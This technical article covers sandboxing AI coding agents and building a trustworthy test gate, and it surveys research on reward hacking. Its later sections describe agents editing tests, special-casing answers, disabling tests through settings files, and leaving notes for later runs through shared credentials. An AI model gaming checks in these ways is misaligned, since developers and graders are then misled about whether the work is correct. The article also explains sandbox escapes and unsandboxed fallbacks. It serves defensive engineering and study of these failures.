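The worst of these flaws gave code back all the access the sandbox had removed. In Judge0, submitted programs could take control of the host, and Docker's copying flaws let code from a container run with the host's root privileges. Docker Sandboxes already used a separate kernel, which did not prevent its flaw. These flaws are a serious objection to treating a microVM as sufficient, and also to the claim that separating authority makes the sandbox unimportant, because that separation depends on the security of the programs that hold the authority.

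No figures for helpers are comparable to Google's bounty results for the kernel, so nobody can say which fails more often. Most kernel exploits depend on memory-management errors, which take skill or an expensive model run to exploit. Most of the helper flaws were logic errors, in which the program accepted a path, a name or an old approval that it should have checked. Such errors can be easier to exploit, but a driver's author can avoid many of them by accepting less from the sandbox, whereas few people can do anything about a kernel flaw except install the patch.

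The remaining risk depends on the task. The date-fix driver takes an exit code, a log and a patch, and runs nothing from the project outside a sandbox. An interactive agent that shares a live directory with an editor, uses Docker and pushes its own commits relies on many more helpers, and its developer cannot inspect them all.

### Rules for a driver

The driver should treat everything from the sandbox as data. A file name, package name or branch name should never become part of a shell command. To pass such a value to another program, the driver can start that program directly with the value as a separate argument, so that no shell reads it as a command. The program may still interpret the value, so the driver should also accept only values that match a narrow pattern. AgentCore's helper needed two repairs because it filtered text that it then gave to a shell. Logs need similar care because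 special characters in them can control the terminal that displays them. Docker now removes these characters from its inspection output.

A privileged step should take everything it depends on from a copy that the sandbox could not change. This is why the date-fix driver recomputes the diff instead of accepting the agent's list of changed files. The Docker Sandboxes proxy had a trustworthy record of the approved domains but used the kit's list instead. If an approval is for a particular patch, the driver should record a cryptographic hash of that patch and ask for approval again if the hash changes.

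Checking for links before opening a file is not enough, because hostile code that is still running could replace the file with a link after the check. Many programs also check only the last part of a path, when an earlier directory may be a link too. Linux 5.6 and later have a system call, `openat2`, that can refuse every symbolic link in a path as it opens the file. The driver should open files with `openat2`, or with a library that uses it, and only after all the sandbox's processes have exited. It should also confirm that it has opened an ordinary file, because opening a named pipe for reading can leave the driver waiting indefinitely. Judge0's flaws show that every file operation needs these precautions, including changing a file's ownership.

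Hooks should be off even in the driver's own clone. A commit could look like this:

```
git -C /srv/driver/app \
  -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null \
  -c core.fsmonitor=false \
  commit -m "Fix date parsing"
```

`-C` makes git work in the driver's clone. The first `-c` option makes git look for hooks in an empty device, so it finds none, and the second turns off a program that git can use to look for changed files. These options are a second precaution, because git has other settings that can start programs. The main protection is that the sandbox could never write to `/srv/driver`. As the missing settings file in Claude Code showed, places where a configuration file could appear need protection as well as the files already there. The driver's tools need the same protection. Docker tells users to keep programs that fetch secrets, and everything those programs load, outside any directory that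 a sandbox can write to.

Every input needs a size limit. A long log can safely be cut off at the limit if people only read it, but the driver should reject a patch that is too long. If the driver cut the patch off before checking it, it might approve the first part and then commit the whole patch. Docker's authorization plugins similarly made decisions on incomplete requests.

Each credential should permit only one action, unlike PocketOS's token. The date-fix driver's write token should expire within minutes and should not allow the driver to read other repositories, change workflows or merge. A proxy that adds a credential to requests should store the permitted destination with the credential and check every request's destination against it. In Docker Sandboxes, a developer can also limit a key to a single sandbox with the `--sandbox` option.

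## When a passing check can be believed

The date-fix driver can handle everything from the sandbox safely and still push a broken patch, because an exit code of zero doesn't always mean that the tests passed. Although the sandbox protects the developer's files from the tests, the patched code runs in the same sandbox as the tests and can interfere with them.

### How code can change its own test result

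`pytest` loads `app/dates.py` into its own process. Python doesn't isolate modules within a process, so the patched code can change anything `pytest` holds in memory, including its record of which tests have passed. The kernel can't block this because it takes no system call.

A patch can cause a false pass by accident. If the patch sets the time zone for the whole process and never resets it, a later test may pass only because of the leftover setting. Code that ends the process early with exit code zero is worse, because the remaining tests never run and the driver still records a pass.

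A shared directory creates similar problems. If the tests are writable, the code can change them, along with any expected results on the disk. If a run crashes before writing its report file, the driver may read the report from the previous run.

An agent can do any of this on purpose to pass a check. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to measure what AI models can do.

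A stronger sandbox does little to prevent false passes. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 agent runs on three benchmarks to find which protections would have closed the routes to a false pass. Restricting system calls and capabilities would have closed them in only about 2 per cent of the affected tasks. Running the grader in a separate environment would have closed them in 82 to 95 per cent, for four of the seven types of flaw studied.

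### What each arrangement guarantees

The earlier `bwrap` command mounts the whole project read-only, so the test files stay the same throughout the run. The read-only mount does not undo changes the patch made beforehand or prevent changes in memory.

The driver can deal with earlier changes by starting a fresh sandbox and putting in its own copy of the tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of five models working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. Every model had edited test files at least once, but the edits never helped because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

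The driver shouldn't discard every change to a test, because many are legitimate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23 per cent of agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13 per cent of other commits. The date fix should come with a new test for the bug. The driver can run the original tests and the new one separately, and check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. If the fix makes an original test obsolete, a person should decide what to do with it.

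Code in `dates.py` can still interfere with `pytest` in memory. To prevent a forged pass, the driver has to keep the expected answers outside the sandbox and compare them with the raw output itself. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a grading system called SplitBench on this principle. Code that takes over the entire test environment still has to produce the right values. For the date fix, the comparison could look like this:

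```python
passed = False
try:
    run = subprocess.run(sandbox_command, input=dates,
                         stdout=subprocess.PIPE, timeout=120)
    if run.returncode == 0:
        passed = json.loads(run.stdout) == expected
except Exception:
    pass
```

`dates` contains inputs such as `03/04/2026`. A small program in the sandbox calls the patched function on each one and prints the result. The correct values, such as `2026-04-03` for a British user, are in `expected`, which never enters the sandbox. A real driver would also limit the size of the output.

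`passed` starts as `False`, and only an exact match changes it, so a crash, a timeout or missing output counts as a failure. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, also gives no credit if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should. OpenAI applies the same principle to Codex's automatic reviewer, so an action does not run if its review breaks down or times out. The opposite rule causes false passes. When Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with the original graders, they found one that had counted crashed tests as passes.

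If the agent has access to the test inputs in advance, it can write code that recognises them and returns the right answers. The driver should therefore test the code on some dates that appear nowhere in the repository, and keep those dates out of the log it returns to the agent, or the agent will have them on its next attempt.

### A patch that changes a test setting

Suppose the project has 212 tests, including one the developer wrote to reproduce the date bug. The patch doesn't fix the bug. It does change the settings file that selects which tests `pytest` runs, so `pytest` now skips the 14 tests about dates. The other 198 pass, and the exit code is zero. The agent may have made the change to save time while working and forgotten to undo it.

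In a second version, the patch adds a configuration file containing code. `pytest` loads such files automatically, and the code can change the results `pytest` reports. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that SWE-bench's grader had this weakness because it restored the test files on its list but left files the agent had added.

| What the driver does | The patch skips the date tests | The patch changes the reported results |
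|---|---|---|
| Mounts the patched project read-only | No warning, because the file changed before the run | No warning |
| Restores the original test files only | No warning, because the settings file is not a test file | No warning |
| Takes only `app/dates.py` from the patch, and everything else from its own copy | The bug's test runs and fails | The added file is absent, but code in `dates.py` could have the same effect |
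| Compares the list of completed tests with its own list | 14 tests are missing | No warning if the false report lists all 212 |
| Compares the returned dates with answers outside the sandbox | The dates are wrong | The dates are wrong |
| Rejects changes to files that the task doesn't need | The driver rejects the patch | The driver rejects the patch, unless the code is in `dates.py` |

In any project, the driver can restore its own files and limit which files a patch may change with almost no extra work. Comparing values outside the sandbox takes more work, because somebody has to write the small program and the expected answers, but it is worth doing for the function the patch is meant to fix.

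### What Bazel and Nix add

A test can also pass because of something nobody declared as an input, such as a library that happens to be on the developer's computer. A hermetic build avoids this by giving each step only its declared inputs. Bazel, a build tool from Google, and Nix, a package manager, both use Linux namespaces to enforce this.

In Bazel, the developer lists the files and tools that a test needs. Bazel creates a new directory with links to them, makes most of the disk read-only and runs the test in that directory. If the date tests need `app/holidays.py` and nobody has listed it, they fail because the file isn't there. By default, though, a test can still use the network and read an unlisted file through its full path on the host. The developer can block network access, for example with `--nosandbox_default_allow_network`.

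Nix is stricter. Its build recipe identifies each input by a path that contains a cryptographic hash, and the build can access little besides those inputs and a temporary directory. It cannot use the network, except in download steps whose recipe gives the file's hash in advance. The command `nix-build --check` repeats a build and reports whether the output differs.

A second machine given the same inputs should get the same test result, so the driver can treat a difference as a warning. But declaring the inputs isn't enough to guarantee the same result, because a test may also depend on the clock or on which of two parallel tasks finishes first. For example, a test that uses today's date can pass until 29 February and then fail.

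Neither tool can check whether an input is correct. If the declared inputs include the patched settings file, a hermetic run skips the date tests on every machine and repeats the same false pass.

### Caches that carry results between runs

Bazel saves a successful test result with a hash of the test's inputs. If the inputs haven't changed the next time, it reports the saved pass without running the test. If a timing-dependent test passes by luck, Bazel can therefore keep reporting that pass until an input changes. The driver can turn off saved test results with `--cache_test_results=no` for the last check before a push.

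Teams often share a cache between machines, and anyone who can write to it can influence other people's results. Only trusted build machines should have write access, and they should not save results from patches that nobody has accepted. Nix normally checks the signatures on packages it downloads from a shared cache, which shows who supplied them but not whether the build was sound.

Ordinary directories can act as caches too. The driver can reuse the `.venv` directory from its own set-up sandbox because the tests have only read access to it, but it should not reuse a `.venv` that the agent could write to.

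Separate tests in one run can also affect each other. Houlamy and colleagues found a task whose tests ran a program's Python half and then its compiled C half in the same environment. The grading depended on the Python code leaving the compiled program unchanged, but the Python code could replace it. SplitBench builds the project once, before it releases any test inputs, and gives each group of tests its own copy of the build.

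A service that several sandboxes can reach may connect runs that should be separate. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, agents used shared credentials on a package server to leave notes for later runs. A read-only package server would have prevented this.

### How often models tamper with tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description, to measure how often they cheated. The models were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating. With one value altered per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks based on SWE-bench, but on only 2.9 per cent of a set of short programming problems.

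Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also used special-casing, in which the code recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not the special-casing. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. For a driver, this suggests showing the agent some tests and holding back others.

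Instructions also affected how often the models cheated. When Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's cheating rate on another set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates overstate the problem in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. CAISI searched SWE-bench Verified logs from five models and found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests. It found no such cases for the other four models, but warns that its search may have missed some. Models attempt shortcuts more often than they succeed with them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, recorded at least one attempted shortcut on 15 of 20 audited tasks, but none earned credit.

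Hidden tests also reveal failures that visible tests miss on large projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores, measured near the worst end of the range, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored answers to the visible tests.

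Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but ordinary bugs may cause much of it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not by itself evidence of cheating. Whether the model cheated matters when judging the model, but the driver should reject the patch either way.

### Audits of benchmark graders

Wang and colleagues used an AI system to look for flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219, and on nine of the benchmarks it scored nearly perfectly without solving a task. The most damaging flaws were graders that shared the agent's environment and graders that relied on output the agent could alter. The system could study each benchmark in full and was looking for flaws, so its scores show that such exploits are possible, not how often agents use them.

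Patching individual flaws often failed. The first round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when the auditor tried again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. Those four already had better isolation. Two more rounds of patches brought their share of vulnerable tasks below 10 per cent, but the other benchmarks had to be redesigned.

SplitBench tests such a design. Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attempts to tamper with the result, and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers included a converted task only if it rejected these attempts.

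In a later, harder experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it, and could read the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 completed attempts. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original task, and none used a flaw in SplitBench itself. SplitBench and the original graders agreed 98.7 per cent of the time on copies of the files from ordinary attempts, so the extra protection rarely changed those results.

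SplitBench's design can't grade a running service or a speed target. Most conversions from one benchmark still rely on the test runner's report of whether old features work, because rewriting thousands of such tests would take a lot of work. SplitBench also runs on Docker containers, so code that took over the host's kernel could reach the answers. The attacker had instructions not to try this.

### How cheating spreads between agents

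A false pass can influence later patches if agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too.

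Rejecting the cheat helped, but it did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the rejected work cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals permission and shows agents a method that works. The effect isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents probably cheat less often in ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and no honest code could pass the faulty tests.

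Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Starting a new agent for each task may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had not seen a cheat. A driver could also keep rejected patches out of the shared record, though Vaid did not test this.

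### What a pass leaves unproved

A sound gate proves only what its tests check. In SplitBench's adversarial experiments, the tests for at least 34 of the 180 tasks accepted work that didn't solve the task. One test checked only that the correct number appeared somewhere in an answer file, so it accepted a file that listed every number below ten million. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that none of the isolation methods they studied made up for weak tests.

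The problem is worse when the agent writes the tests as well as the code. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark that works this way, acknowledges that a pass on a new feature shows only that the code and the tests agree. If the agent always reads `03/04/2026` as 4 March, it may make the same mistake in both.

*TestJack* (2026) proposes generating new tests for each patch, aimed at requirements the patch may have missed. The method keeps only tests that a known correct solution passes. A developer fixing a new bug has no such solution, so someone still has to decide what results the tests should expect.

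## What isolation costs and whether people keep it switched on

A sandbox adds little time to a test gate, even with a separate kernel, because the driver can start it before a patch arrives. The bigger drawback is that some tools stop working inside the sandbox, and developers who need them may turn it off.

### Start-up time

The best-known Firecracker figures are from 2020, when Agache and colleagues reported that a microVM reached application code in under 125 milliseconds (ms) and added less than 5 MB of memory, not counting the memory the guest itself used. They also reported that one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. On Amazon's I3.metal servers, the monitor program took about 12 ms to start and the guest another 125 ms, according to LWN.

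*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a new operating system for short cloud jobs, reports newer figures from a server with two ten-core Intel Xeon processors and 32 GiB of memory. The test measured the time from request to reply for a small web server that returns a 32-byte message, with nothing running beforehand. The median was 3 ms for an ordinary process, 161 ms for gVisor and 1,055 ms for Firecracker. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, took 69 ms.

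The eightfold increase in Firecracker's reported start time over six years comes at least partly from a broader measurement. The newer figure also covers creating network devices and answering the request, whereas the older one stops when the guest reaches application code. One in a hundred gVisor starts took more than 1.18 seconds, which the median does not show.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares Docker with the paper's own sandbox, which uses Landlock and seccomp, by timing the command `/bin/echo` on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 8 GB of memory. The new sandbox took about 6 ms in total, and Docker took about 44 times as long. The paper also lists bubblewrap at about 30 ms, but Wang and Zheng did not measure it. Both papers promote a new system, so their authors had a reason to choose workloads that suit it.

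### The added time for 10,000 gate runs

Starting a fresh Firecracker sandbox for every run would add about 10,520 seconds over 10,000 runs, since each run takes 1,055 ms, compared with 3 ms for an unsandboxed program.

A driver can instead keep a pool of running sandboxes, so each run adds only the time needed to communicate with one. In *Nanvix*, a request and reply took 0.12 ms with an ordinary process, 0.24 ms with Firecracker and 0.39 ms with gVisor. For Docker, *Nexus* (2026) compares the same program in a container and in a plain directory tree on the same kernel. Over 240,000 requests, the container's median extra time ranged from 0.026 to 1.187 ms, depending on the size and number of simultaneous requests.

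| Isolation | Machine | Added start-up time per run | 10,000 runs without a pool | 10,000 runs with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | None; listed estimate | 30 ms | 5 minutes | Little need for one |
| Docker | Ryzen workstation | 260 ms | 43 minutes | 0.3 to 12 seconds |
| gVisor | Xeon server | 158 ms | 26 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Firecracker, booted | Xeon server | 1,052 ms | 2 hours 55 minutes | 1 second |
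| Firecracker, from a snapshot | Xeon server | 66 ms | 11 minutes | 1 second |

The table does not show that gVisor starts faster than Docker, because the figures come from different machines and workloads. A driver that starts gVisor through Docker pays for both. The bubblewrap row is the weakest, but a driver's author can easily replace it by timing 100 empty sandboxes:

```
time for i in $(seq 100); do
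  bwrap --unshare-all --ro-bind / / true
done
```

The last column leaves out the time to copy each patch into its sandbox. A pool doesn't reduce the total work, because the driver should use each sandbox only once and start another in the background. If the tests take two seconds and a microVM takes one second to start, starting one replacement at a time is enough. If the tests take half a second, the driver has to start at least two at once.

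Starting many sandboxes at the same time can sharply reduce the number of requests a server handles. *Nanvix* replayed a minute of real cloud traffic, with a new sandbox for every request. The server sustained 4,310 requests a second with ordinary processes, 43 with Firecracker, even from snapshots, and fewer than 9 with gVisor. Memory had not run out, so *Nanvix* attributes the limit to competition for other resources on the host. A service that runs code for thousands of customers has to plan for this, but a developer testing one patch at a time will not notice it.

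### Packages, memory and running speed

Preparing packages can take far longer than starting a kernel. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a container whose image included the large Python packages pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With none of the image stored on the machine, the container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. At 17.4 seconds each, 10,000 runs would add about 48 hours. The date-fix driver avoids this delay by installing the packages once and mounting them read-only in every test sandbox.

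Read-only packages can also load more slowly. Python translates source files into bytecode before running them and normally saves the result beside the source. It can't do that on a read-only mount, so it may have to translate the same files in every run. When Sivaraman and colleagues loaded the three packages separately without saved bytecode, each took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds, and translation accounted for more than half of that. With bytecode prepared in advance, each took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. The set-up sandbox should therefore compile the packages before the driver mounts them.

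Restoring a snapshot taken after a package had loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. A sandbox restored this way can begin testing sooner than an unsandboxed program that has to load the package from disk.

The small differences in *Nexus* suggest that namespaces add very little work once the tests are running. Docker can still be slower under load. With 50 simultaneous clients, Wang and Zheng found that the Redis database handled about 76 per cent as many requests in Docker as outside it. Their own sandbox showed no measurable loss in that test, but when it had to check every network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, compared with 19 in Docker.

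gVisor slows down file access more. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment on Kubernetes, reports that sequential reads took about 20 to 40 per cent longer and that each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 ms. The paper considers this acceptable because a reply from the AI model takes 500 to 3,000 ms. That argument works for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model. It is less convincing for a test gate, which makes no model calls and may open thousands of files.

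Virtual machines also tend to hold more memory than their programs use, because the host can't always reclaim what the guest has freed. *ParaCell* (2026) tested HyperAlloc, an existing method for returning this memory, while Claude Code worked on tasks from SWE-bench. With HyperAlloc, the host set aside an average of 15.9 per cent more memory than the guest was using. For 20 guests using 1 GiB each, the excess would come to about 3 GiB. ParaCell's own method reduced it to 0.4 per cent.

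### What stops working

Docker's command-line program depends on a service that runs outside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need Docker have a reason to choose a microVM with its own Docker service.

File watchers can fail for a similar reason. Jest, a JavaScript test runner, can use Watchman, a background service that reports which files have changed. Programs contact Watchman through a Unix socket, and it stores its records outside the project, so a sandbox can interfere with both. Anthropic recommends running `jest --no-watchman`. A gate doesn't need Watchman, because it runs the tests once and doesn't wait for changes.

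Tools that contact new network hosts are harder to accommodate. Claude Code asks the user about a new domain unless a rule or its classifier already allows or blocks it, and in an unattended run nobody may be there to answer. Listing every host in advance is difficult because an agent decides what it needs as it works. In 30.8 per cent of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. The date-fix gate is easier to accommodate because the project already lists its packages.

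Other tools, such as `npm` and `terraform`, may need to write outside the project. Anthropic advises adding the specific directory to `allowWrite` instead of exempting the tool from the sandbox entirely.

Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) fails to start inside an unprivileged container. It needs to mount a fresh `/proc` to hide processes outside its sandbox. Container managers hide sensitive parts of `/proc` by mounting something over them, and the kernel blocks unprivileged processes from mounting a fresh copy because the hidden parts would reappear in it.

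Claude Code's workaround is a setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, which exposes the container's existing `/proc` to the inner sandbox. Sandboxed commands can then read information about other processes in the container, possibly including tokens in the agent's environment variables. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens security and recommends it only when the container already provides the necessary isolation.

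OpenAI suggests turning off Codex's inner sandbox in this situation and relying on the container. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and limits the advice to trusted repositories. The alternative is to grant the container the capabilities that `bwrap` needs, which strengthens the inner sandbox but can weaken the container. A test gate can avoid the choice if the driver starts the agent's container and the test sandbox side by side.

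### What happens when the sandbox gets in the way

If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and falls back to running without its sandbox. It may also retry a blocked command outside, subject to the normal approval rules. Two settings turn these fallbacks into failures:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
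  }
}
```

With `failIfUnavailable` enabled, Claude Code won't start if it can't set up the sandbox. Another setting prevents it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. An organisation can impose both through managed settings, which override a developer's own values. But a developer can still add programs to `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's manual describes no way to lock that list.

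Users can also turn off only part of the sandbox. A Claude Code setting added in July 2026, `sandbox.filesystem.disabled`, turns off the file restrictions (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates*). This may keep some developers from abandoning the sandbox entirely, but Anthropic argues that file and network restrictions depend on each other.

| Situation | Claude Code's default | Codex's default |
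|---|---|---|
| First use | No sandbox | Sandbox on |
| Network access for commands | Approval for each new domain, once the sandbox is on | Off |
| A command needs to leave the sandbox | May retry outside after approval | Asks for approval |
| Setting that prevents exceptions | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | `--ask-for-approval never`, with a sandbox mode selected |

The Codex option `--ask-for-approval never` is safer than it may sound. When combined with `--sandbox workspace-write`, Codex works within the sandbox and can't ask for an exception. By contrast, `--yolo` removes both the approvals and the sandbox.

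A driver that calls `bwrap` directly has no such fallback unless its author writes one. If the kernel refuses to create a namespace, `bwrap` exits with an error and the tests never start. The driver should report this as a sandbox failure, so that nobody mistakes it for a bug in the patch, and should not retry without the sandbox.

### Eleven coding agents compared

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of 11 agent programs to compare how they work, including how they isolate commands. They used July 2026 releases for nine and older code for Aider and Claude Code. They also compared eight of the programs with their April versions.

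| Isolation | Programs |
|---|---|
| Built-in operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code (optional) |
| A container or other environment that the user can select | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None by default | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Tools in the middle row may still run commands without isolation. Hermes, for example, offers six places to run commands, but its local option uses no operating-system sandbox. OpenClaw is also unusual in this group because it passes coding tasks to other agents.

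Small budgets don't fully explain the missing sandboxes. In April, the two largest programs in the study were the only two with built-in sandboxes on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Barbaste and colleagues suspected that size and sandboxing were connected. They dropped the idea after adding Hermes and OpenCode, which are comparably large. Hermes relies mainly on detecting malicious instructions and dangerous commands, and OpenCode analyses the syntax of each command to apply detailed permission rules. Neither approach limits what a process can do once it has started.

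Pi's developers defend leaving out a sandbox by arguing that a partial one inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They let users add isolation through extensions. Their concern is reasonable, since Claude Code's file tools run outside its shell sandbox. But even a partial sandbox can stop a faulty clean-up script, which a warning in a manual does not do.

A separate program can also isolate agents that lack their own sandbox. Omnigent, a Databricks tool that manages other coding agents, has a sandbox built on bubblewrap and seccomp, so each agent's developers don't have to build one. However, Omnigent does not apply the sandbox in the same way to every agent.

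Barbaste and colleagues read the agents' code but did not run them side by side, so their study shows what each program offers but not how often people use it or how well it resists attack. The Claude Code findings are the least certain because they come from a source snapshot that circulated publicly in March 2026, not from an official release, and the product had changed considerably by July. The researchers warn that feature lists go out of date within weeks. In June, Google also replaced Gemini CLI for consumers with a closed-source successor, so one of the three built-in sandboxes now reaches fewer people.

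### A strong boundary against one that stays on

Nobody has published a good measurement of how often developers switch their sandboxes off. The closest evidence is a survey by Prasakis, in which fewer than 40 per cent of coding-agent users ran a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and online groups at Georgia Tech, and treats the answers as anecdotal. Some Codex users may have had a sandbox without knowing it, since Codex turns it on by default.

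A weaker sandbox that developers tolerate as the default can prevent more damage than a stronger one they avoid, and this is clearest with accidents. To take invented numbers, if a light sandbox would stop 80 per cent of accidental deletions and developers leave it on for 95 per cent of commands, it prevents 76 per cent of the deletions. A microVM that would stop every accidental deletion, but that developers use for only 40 per cent of commands, prevents 40 per cent.

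A malicious package can attack in every run. If each run has an independent 5 per cent chance of happening outside the sandbox, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and one such run is enough to steal a key. A sandbox that is usually on offers little lasting protection against this threat, so refusing to run code without the sandbox matters more than making it slightly stronger.

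Convenience can also encourage developers to use a sandbox. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, which gave developers a reason to turn it on. Claude Code's auto mode has since weakened that incentive by removing many prompts without a sandbox. Codex's approach is more dependable because it requires no initial decision from the user.

It is therefore better to start an interactive agent in a light sandbox that is on by default, and to use a microVM for work that needs Docker or unfamiliar packages. A test gate doesn't need the same compromise. The date-fix driver runs one known command, with no new hosts and no file watcher, and nobody waits for permission to continue. Even without a pool, booting a microVM would add about a second to each run, and developers would have no reason to turn it off.
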